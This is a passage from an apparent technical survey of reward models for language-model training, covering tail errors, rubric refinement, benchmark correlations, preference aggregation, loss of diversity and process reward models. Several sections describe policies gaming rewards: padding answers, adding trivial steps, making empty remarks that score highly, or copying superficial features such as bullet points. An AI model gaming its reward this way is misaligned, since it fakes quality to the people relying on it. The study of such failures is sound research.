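How rare the wrongly scored answers must be depends on the length of training, T, which is roughly the number of updates multiplied by their size. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, the answers' feature vectors have length at most 1, and we want the two policies to differ on no more than 1% of their probability. The theorem then requires the wrongly scored answers to have a total starting probability below about one in 2 million for T = 1, and below one in 48 billion for T = 2. The guarantee doesn't cover a fault with a probability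 of one in 10,000 in either case, although such a fault may still do no harm.

This objection to the rare-error argument is strong when training is short, but weaker when a fault covers many answers, because the theorem counts their total probability. For example, padded answers are common as a group, even though any particular one may be extremely rare. The theorem gives no protection under best-of-n sampling, because that method picks the highest-scoring answer at once.

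### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that what matters most is whether a reward model ranks the best answers correctly. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They assume that the proxy reward is a function f of this rank, and that f rearranges the ranks but leaves them evenly spread. If training reaches the best policy for a given β, its win rate against the starting policy is

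∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here u is an answer's rank by proxy reward, and f⁻¹(u) is its true rank. The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high proxy reward. With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth by proxy reward and less than 1% from the bottom half. The KL divergence depends only on β, so it is exactly the same for a faulty reward model of this kind as for a perfect one.

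The table gives the win rates that follow from the formula when the proxy reverses the order of some answers and ranks the others correctly.

| Answers in reverse order | β = 0.2 | β = 0.04 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Worst half | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Best tenth | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| Best half | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Mistakes among the best half clearly do more damage than mistakes among the worst half. But if the proxy is wrong only in a small region at the top, the formula gives a milder drop in win rate than the collapse Zhang and colleagues describe. When the proxy reverses the order of the best fraction c, it gives the highest score to the answer with true rank 1 − c, so the win rate tends to 1 − c as β shrinks. Reversing the best tenth never lowers the win rate by more than ten percentage points.

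Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ranking the best answers correctly is sufficient, but this can fail if the reward model ranks bad answers above them. The formula weights answers by their proxy reward, whatever their true quality. Suppose f moves the worst 0.01% of answers to the very top and leaves all the others in perfect order. The win rate then falls towards zero as β shrinks, even though the reward model still ranks excellent answers above good ones. When Zhang and colleagues examine errors among the worst answers, they only change the order within that group, so none of those answers rises above a good one.

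The assumption that proxy reward is a function of true rank also rules out a common kind of error, because it requires equally good answers to get equal scores. A real reward model may give a high score to a worthless answer with an impressive list of references and correctly give a low score to a worthless answer without one. The one-in-10,000 example involved this kind of error.

### Rubrics that separate great answers

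Zhang and colleagues tested their idea by training an 8-billion-parameter model against rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which criteria an answer met. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two answers from other models and added criteria that distinguished them. When it refined a rubric repeatedly, it compared the two answers that currently scored highest. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring a call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

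The table shows how often GPT-4.1, now acting as the judge, preferred the trained policy's medical answers to those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. It also shows the rubrics' accuracy, or how often they matched the judge's preferences, on pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones for 1,000 random training prompts. Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

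| Source of the rubric | Health win rate | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refinement also raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance and from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts. In longer training runs on health and finance, it delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

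The accuracy figures broadly support the theory, since refinement improved accuracy more on strong answers than on weak ones. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because using more diverse answers raised the win rate by 3 points while accuracy on strong answers fell slightly.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could exaggerate the gain. However, the policy's score also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria curated by experts. The refined rubrics may also have helped by passing on medical knowledge from the stronger models' answers, which is harder to rule out. Training the policy to imitate such answers gave a win rate of 25.8%, which was higher than with the unrefined rubrics but not higher than with the best refined ones.

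Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) provide separate support in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. With PPO, a reward model's accuracy at telling high-ranking answers from middling ones best predicted the trained policy's gold reward. With best-of-n sampling, which optimised less strongly in their experiments, accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones was the best predictor. The part of the quality range where accuracy matters most therefore moves upwards as optimisation gets stronger.

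### Rare excellence

Accuracy at the top is hard to get from ordinary preference labels because the starting policy writes few excellent answers. If one answer in 1,000 is excellent, only one random pair in a million contains two excellent answers. At that rate, Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would probably include no such pair, so a reward model trained on them would have no direct evidence of what separates one excellent answer from another.

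Developers can take excellent answers from a stronger model, as Zhang and colleagues did for their rubrics. But an ordinary reward model may learn superficial features of the stronger model's writing instead of what makes its answers good. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such answers to an ordinary reward model's training data, the reward model did not guide the policy any better. They note that other researchers have succeeded with far larger collections of up to 20 million samples, which are hard to assemble in a specialised field such as medicine.

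Even a perfect reward may not lead the policy to a rare excellent answer. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. In the formula for logits, the excellent answer gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre one gets 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The policy therefore learns the mediocre answer first. Shang and colleagues prove that it can then keep favoring that answer for an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer was rare enough at the start.

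A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1 would remove the trap. Shang and colleagues call such a mistake a beneficial error. They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both.

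### Rare disaster

Missing a rare disaster can harm users much more than missing a rare excellent answer, which only deprives them of an improvement. Suppose an assistant's answers about medicine doses are normally worth 1 to the user, but one in 100,000 recommends a fatal dose, which counts as a loss of 1,000,000. The assistant's average true utility is about 1 − 10 = −9. A more cautious assistant, whose answers are worth 0.9 and never contain this error, is far better. Yet judges who compare random answers from the two would almost always prefer the first assistant's.

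Unlike in heavy-tailed reward error, the extreme values here are in true utility, and the proxy's scores may all look ordinary. Finding a failure is hard because someone has to inspect so many answers. The chance that N random answers include no failure is (1 − 0.00001)^N, which gives the following numbers.

| Chance of seeing at least one failure | Random answers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69,315 |
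| 95% | 299,572 |
| 99% | 460,515 |

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, researchers need about 150,000 preference labels, each comparing two answers, for a 95% chance of including at least one example. That is more than twice as many labels as Stiennon and colleagues published. A reward model can learn little from one example, and collecting 100 would take about 10 million answers. Researchers would need about 2.4 million answers from each of two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails once in 100,000 answers and the other fails twice as often.

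All these figures assume that judges recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the numbers double.

Optimisation can change how often the failure occurs, so a low failure rate in the starting policy does not guarantee a low rate afterwards. If the reward model scores fatal advice above everything else, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers raises its frequency from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. If the reward model scores it below everything else, the same procedure practically eliminates it.

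Targeted testing needs far fewer labels, but someone must first suspect where the failures occur. If the fatal advice occurs mainly in answers about one drug, and one in 100 of those answers is fatal, labeling 299 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fatal answer.

### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with better and worse answers. A high score is useful only if it predicts how good the trained policy will be. Researchers have tested whether it does by optimising policies against many reward models and comparing the policies' quality with the reward models' benchmark accuracy.

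Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and trained policies with PPO against 17 of these reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and measured the gain in gold reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer.

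| Source | Correlation with accuracy, best-of-n | Correlation with accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | Rough signal only |
| Shang and colleagues | – | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | – | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the sources used different reward models, tasks and kinds of correlation. Still, reward model accuracy predicts best-of-n sampling results fairly well and reinforcement learning results much less reliably. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, low benchmark scores predicted poor results to some extent, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies.

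One reason for the difference is that best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. If two equally likely answers score 0.51 and 0.49, each is 0.01 from the average. If they score 1 and 0, each is 0.5 from the average, and the policy gradient is 50 times larger. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if its scores barely vary across the answers the policy is likely to give.

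An experiment confirmed the effect by compressing a gold model's scores without changing their order. The compressed version ranked every pair correctly, but it raised gold reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the proxy's advantage can disappear, because gold reward levels off sooner under the proxy and may fall. Variation in the scores therefore speeds up training, but accuracy is still needed for gold reward to keep rising.

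How well a reward model works also depends on the policy it is used to train. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one varied with the starting policy. Malik and colleagues found that even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy when the two came from different model families. They recommend using a successful reward model's data and training method to train a new reward model from the policy's family, instead of using the finished one.

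Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of a benchmark missing an important difference between judges. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of its abilities, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

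On one benchmark, 59% of the correct choices by the judge RRM-32B came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for another judge, Qwen3-14B. If someone says their presentation went badly, for example, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

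When Lai and colleagues counted a judge's choice as correct only if its reasons also matched the reference, the correlation between judges' accuracy and the trained policy's performance rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The result is promising, but it comes from a small set of judges, several of which they had trained specifically to give matching reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them. A judge's written reasons also may not be what determined its choice.

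Other attempts to improve the benchmarks have had more modest or less certain results. Shang and colleagues stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scored below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to favour such an answer. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not help consistently, so errors on rare answers were probably not the main reason for the weak correlations in those experiments. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

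These correlations are weak evidence about rare disasters. RewardBench 2 contains roughly 7,500 answers, counting four per prompt, and a random sample of that size has only about a 7% chance of including a one-in-100,000 failure. The tests of the trained policies are also too small to reveal one, so a reward model could do well on both the benchmark and those tests and still score the fatal dose above a safe one.

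## One score for many people and many answers

An answer that recommends a fatal dose is bad for every user, but people often disagree about which of two harmless answers is better. When developers train one reward model on everyone's labels, it combines those disagreements into a single score for each answer. The model also scores each answer separately, so the score can't reflect what an answer adds to others the user already has.

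### Judges who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge was following. The judge in the CUDA example lacked a fact, but here the judge may know everything relevant, and the fact that explains the choice is missing from the reward model's input.

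In one hypothetical example, an assistant helps American school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who can't afford college without it.

Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. A's average utility is 0.6 and B's is 4. But if every user picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores A about 0.41 higher than B.

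More labels would not help. If the minority valued B at 1 instead of 10, the labels would be the same, but A would be better on average, by 0.6 to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities.

Real judges are less consistent about choices they hardly care about, so their labels partly reflect strength of preference. If each judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, members of the majority pick A only 73% of the time, and B wins 56% of all comparisons. This correction is limited because the formula's choice probabilities barely change once the difference in utility is large. If the majority valued A at 3, A would win 57% of comparisons, although its average utility would be 1.8 against 4 for B.

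One can also object to average utility as a standard. It assumes that one person's 10 represents ten times as much utility as another person's 1, but ratings don't establish this because people may use the scale differently.

### A voting rule inside the reward model

With only two answers, pooling people's comparisons amounts to a majority vote. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another. The theorem assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

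At the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score.

This voting rule behaves oddly when we add an answer C that is a slightly worse version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, the majority ranks both below A, and the minority ranks both above A.

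| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. So the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included in the comparisons.

Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the majority here falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would return to first place.

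The Borda count is equivalent to converting each person's utilities into percentile ranks and averaging them, so very strong preferences count for less than they would in average utility. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The two methods rank answers in the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This condition reasonably describes careless mistakes by judges who agree on what they want, but not the Pell Grant example, where judges disagree mostly about one kind of answer.

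### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the distribution is normal, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an answer's scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the prediction is 76%. If both are 3, it falls to 59%. Wide distributions thus mark answers on which the labels conflict.

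They tested this on a public dataset in which half the labels recorded which reply was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. The reward models weren't told which kind each label was. When the models were trained on only one kind, differences between the answers' mean scores accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. With both kinds combined, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected the missing information.

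They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. When they scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the better version of their method made this mistake for 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. They tested only the scorers, so these results are not direct evidence about a policy trained on them.

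A spread of scores doesn't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the example with two answers, the version that uses a normal distribution has to give A the higher mean, because A won 60% of the time. The version that assigns separate probabilities to a range of scores could fit the same labels whichever answer has the higher mean.

Developers must also decide how to handle the disagreements they find. Scoring a response by the bottom of its distribution of ratings gives whoever objects most something close to a veto. That makes sense when a user asks for instructions on building a weapon. For poetry, it favours a poem that everyone finds acceptable over one that half the readers love and half dislike.

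Sometimes the assistant can avoid choosing one answer for everyone by finding out which group a user belongs to. Giving A to the majority and B to the minority has an average utility of 4.6, compared with 4 for always giving B. If the assistant can't find out, it could offer both answers and let each user choose. This also yields 4.6, ignoring the extra reading, but no score for a single answer would reward offering both.

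### Why variety earns nothing

For a given prompt, the expected reward of a policy is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y)

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its individual answers, so it can't exceed the highest of those rewards. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer is therefore optimal. Training for best-of-n sampling with a single reward function doesn't change this, as GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*.

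Suppose a scientist asks repeatedly for research ideas, and ten ideas each have a reward of 1. A policy that always proposes the same one of these ideas gets the same average reward as a policy that proposes all ten equally often. If the reward model instead scores one idea at 1.01 and the others at 1, the only optimal policy is to propose that idea every time.

Giving equally good answers exactly the same reward doesn't preserve variety either. In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, an answer's logit changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the average reward. Suppose two equally good ideas start at 60% and 20% and have a reward of 1, while everything else has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the logit increases are proportional to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the first idea and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the second,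 which widens the first idea's lead.

A KL penalty makes some variety optimal, because the best policy is then the starting policy reweighted by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The derivation of DPO uses the same result. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that equally rewarded answers keep their starting proportions, so the penalty can preserve the existing variety among them but cannot increase it.

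Small differences in score also weaken this protection. If two stories start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other at β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. A stronger penalty reduces this effect but may lower accuracy. In the experiments of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), variety kept falling without a penalty. Adding one preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

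### Rewarding a set of answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the objective instead. They sample several answers from the policy and a reward function from a distribution that represents different users or different guesses about what is right, then count only the best answer under that function.

Suppose two kinds of user are equally common and each is satisfied by a different answer. If each user gets two draws, a policy that always gives the same answer satisfies half the users. A policy that gives each answer half the time satisfies 75%, because a user is dissatisfied only if both draws give the wrong answer. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when several reward functions are equally likely and each has a different right answer, the unique best policy gives all the right answers equally often. If the two kinds of user make up 60% and 40%, the best policy for two draws gives their answers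 60% and 40% of the time.

In training, each answer's credit is the amount the best reward would drop without it. If two answers are identical, removing one doesn't lower the best reward, so neither gets any credit.

They tried this on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each requiring a correct solution within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new method covered all four ranges and was just as accurate overall. In another experiment, eight judges scored each solution, and the number of judges with the right answer was six, three or one. The new method handled the bad judges better than both ordinary training and the pessimistic methods of combining scores.

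These results show that the objective works when a computer can check correctness. For stories or research ideas, pooled comparisons don't contain the distribution of reward functions, so someone still has to supply it, which means deciding whose tastes count and how much.

Independent draws also waste effort, since two draws from the half-and-half policy give the same answer half the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) avoids this by training a model to write several distinct answers in one reply and rewarding it for how many are correct, but this reward requires a list of correct answers.

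Adding a bonus for being different is simpler but encourages reward hacking. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that a policy can earn such a bonus with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers, so it gives the bonus only to answers above a quality threshold. Even valid, varied answers may be of little use to the user. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which counts the distinct correct solutions a model finds, cautions that an unusual solution can pass every check and still be risky or costly.

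### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers were to one another on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The researchers converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and compared these on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

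Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary, which raises their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas were above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. In Jiang's data, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess similarity is real but much smaller than the original comparison suggests, and the current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

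Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that models concentrate on a few ideas. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers involved a river, as did 90.2% of the answers they obtained from Jiang's models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that AI systems had written most of the submissions.

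The strongest rewordings of the prompt, such as asking for the work of a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Judges who like the familiar

The linearity argument explains why training may destroy variety, but not which answers remain. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of variety to typicality bias, judges' tendency to prefer familiar text.

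The bias can undo the protection of a KL penalty. Suppose judges add α · log π₀(y) to an answer's quality, so that text the starting model finds likely gets a bonus. The best policy under the penalty is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality/β)

If two stories are equally good but the starting model writes one three times as often as the other, that 3 to 1 ratio becomes 9 to 1 when α = β and 243 to 1 when α = 4β. A more accurate reward model would only reproduce the bias more closely, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as preference data grows.

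Factors other than preference labels also reduce variety. The same paper reports that in some model families variety falls most while the model is learning to imitate good answers, before any preference training, and that some models are more varied than the human data they are compared with. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data, which a better reward would not have kept out.

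Jiang and colleagues also examined how well scorers match people when tastes differ. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models, four language-model judges and 56 language models' estimates of how likely each answer was. The scorers agreed with people substantially less on answers of similar quality and on answers that divided the raters.

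Part of that drop occurs because correlation falls when ratings vary less, even if the scorer's errors stay the same size. If people's average ratings and a scorer's independent errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between scores and ratings is 0.71. Among answers whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, it falls to 0.45 with the same errors. The finding is still a warning for training, because when a reward model gives different scores to equally good stories, optimisation magnifies those small differences.

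### Whether preferences are enough

A separate reward model for each person would still assume that one score can capture that person's values. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it often can't. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as tact or cruelty that both describe and evaluate an action. A record of their choices leaves out those reasons. Some values, like justice and mercy in the earlier example, may also have no common scale.

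Tan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward from preferences is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. They think an assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have agreed on.

Comparisons may be enough to guide choices in cases like those the judges saw. A reward model doesn't have to represent tact if it reliably scores the tactful reply higher, and people manage to choose between values they find hard to compare. In new cases, though, the judges' reasons matter, and the comparisons don't record them. Judges who prefer a comforting reply to a blunt one may think that comfort is always better, or only that these particular patients weren't ready for the prognosis. Both reasons produce the same label, but they support different replies to a patient who asks how long they have to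 live.

Values that have no common scale are also a bigger problem than the reply suggests. Suppose a family can't decide between a funny eulogy and a solemn one, and picks each half the time. The writer then corrects a misspelt name in the funny version. The family prefers the corrected version to the old one 95% of the time, but is still torn between it and the solemn eulogy. No set of scores fits all three preferences. The even split gives the original funny version and the solemn one equal scores, and the 95% preference puts the corrected version about 2.9 above the old one, so the formula predicts that the family will choose the corrected version over the solemn one 95% of the time. A policy trained on scores like these would nearly always write the funny eulogy, even though the family would rather see both.

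## Rewarding the steps instead of the result

Most of the reward models described so far score a finished answer. Process supervision rewards each step, usually with scores from a process reward model. Outcome supervision rewards only the result, such as a final line that matches an answer key. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the difference by what the learner receives. Both kinds of supervision provide the whole sequence of steps, but only process supervision labels whether each step is correct.

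### The case for labelling steps

Process supervision gives denser feedback than a single label on the final answer, because labels on the steps show where a solution went wrong. With only the single label, training on a 20-step solution that ends in a wrong answer makes all 20 steps less likely, including the sound ones before the mistake.

Process supervision also avoids rewarding a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who checks only the answer would give full marks, although the method fails for nearly every other fraction.

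In open-ended work, a judge who sees the steps can also reward a search for contrary studies that the finished report doesn't reveal.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured both wrong final answers and faulty reasoning. Outcome feedback reduced wrong answers with relatively few labels, but sound reasoning required process feedback or something close to it. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. That recommendation favours process feedback for open-ended tasks, but the experiment could not test it on such tasks because word problems have answer keys.

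Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to harder mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their human labellers produced 800,000 step labels, which cover only 12,000 problems according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). To compare kinds of label directly, Lightman and colleagues sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model, then trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label. A large process reward model, used in place of human labellers, labelled each step for the first kind and the whole solution for the second. The third kind came from checking the final answer.

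This design helps separate the benefit of denser feedback from that of excluding lucky answers. Whole-solution verdicts from the large model worked better than final-answer checks, which suggests that lucky answers do harm. Verdicts on each step worked better than both alternatives at every amount of data, so denser feedback helped too. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues warn that their dataset probably exaggerates the problem of lucky answers.

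### Labels without human judges

Later researchers mostly tried to avoid the cost of human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes several continuations of a partial solution, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the label for the latest step. If six of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.15. Liu and colleagues describe a refinement that uses binary search to look for the first error, which takes about five checks instead of 32 for a 32-step solution.

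Rahman and colleagues labeled the steps in solutions without using an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each step 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. These labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A process reward model trained on the labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The score was slightly lower, 66.4, when the checking model was also given the right answer. Access to the answer led the checking model to pass flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to fail sound steps in solutions that didn't.

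Other developers train verifiers that write out their reasoning, and *LeanPRM* (2026) surveys this work. Most of it is about mathematics and other formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that when a system looks things up as it works, checking a step also requires checking that the passages the system found support that step.

### From many scores to one

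A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but developers usually need a single number to choose between solutions or train a policy. The table shows four common rules for combining step scores, applied to invented solutions whose steps are scored between 0 and 1.

| Solution | Last step | Minimum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, each 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
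| Five steps, the third 0.2 and the others 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Twenty steps, each 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| One empty remark, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Using the last score makes sense if each score estimates the chance of final success given all the steps so far. If each score records only whether that step is correct, the last score doesn't reflect the mistake in the second solution.

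Scoring a solution by the minimum of its step scores makes it only as good as its worst step, which suits a proof. But the minimum gives no credit for progress, so a policy can score well by claiming nothing that might be wrong. The average credits every good step, so a policy can dilute a mistake by adding trivial steps.

Multiplying the step scores gives the chance that the whole solution is free of errors, provided each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct. The product favours short solutions, so five steps scored at 0.9 beat twenty more careful steps scored at 0.95. The empty remark ranks first or ties for first under every rule.

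In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) chose the rule for combining step scores based on how each reward model was trained. They used the last score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of success, and the minimum score for a Qwen model, which is trained to find the first error.

### Sound steps in a poor solution

Even perfect correctness labels can miss what makes a solution good. Every line of a proof may be true while the proof gets no closer to its conclusion. Conversely, a step that looks weak can open up the problem. To factorise x⁴ + 4, one can add and subtract 4x²:

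x⁴ + 4 = (x⁴ + 4x² + 4) − 4x² = (x² + 2)² − (2x)² = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)

The first step makes the expression longer and looks pointless to anyone who hasn't noticed the difference of two squares.

Two sound steps may also rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, one step may assume n is even and infer that 4 divides n², and a later step may assume n is odd and infer that 8 divides n² − 1. Both inferences are valid, but a solution can't use both results for the same n. As with the two modules that wrote dates differently, the fault appears only when someone compares the parts. A process reward model can catch it only if it reads the earlier steps along with the current one.

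Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing step has no score. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) therefore gives each medical problem in a note a completeness score as well as its step scores. In one example, the plan for a neck strain left out an MRI scan, and the completeness score was 0.11.

Whether a step is useful also depends on the question. Tiwari and colleagues altered thousands of worked solutions or their questions and measured the average change in the scores given by two 7-billion-parameter reward models.

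| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, same reasoning | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Removing the question barely changed the Qwen scores, which suggests that these scores depend mostly on how the steps follow from one another. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Skywork reliably penalises a mismatched question and Qwen largely fails to, but these averages from their appendix don't show that contrast.

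### Correctness and contribution

A step's label for correctness can conflict with its label for contribution to final success. Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step may not raise the chance of a correct final answer. To define contribution exactly, let V_i be the chance of success after step i if a particular policy finishes the work. The contribution of step i is then V_i − V_(i−1).

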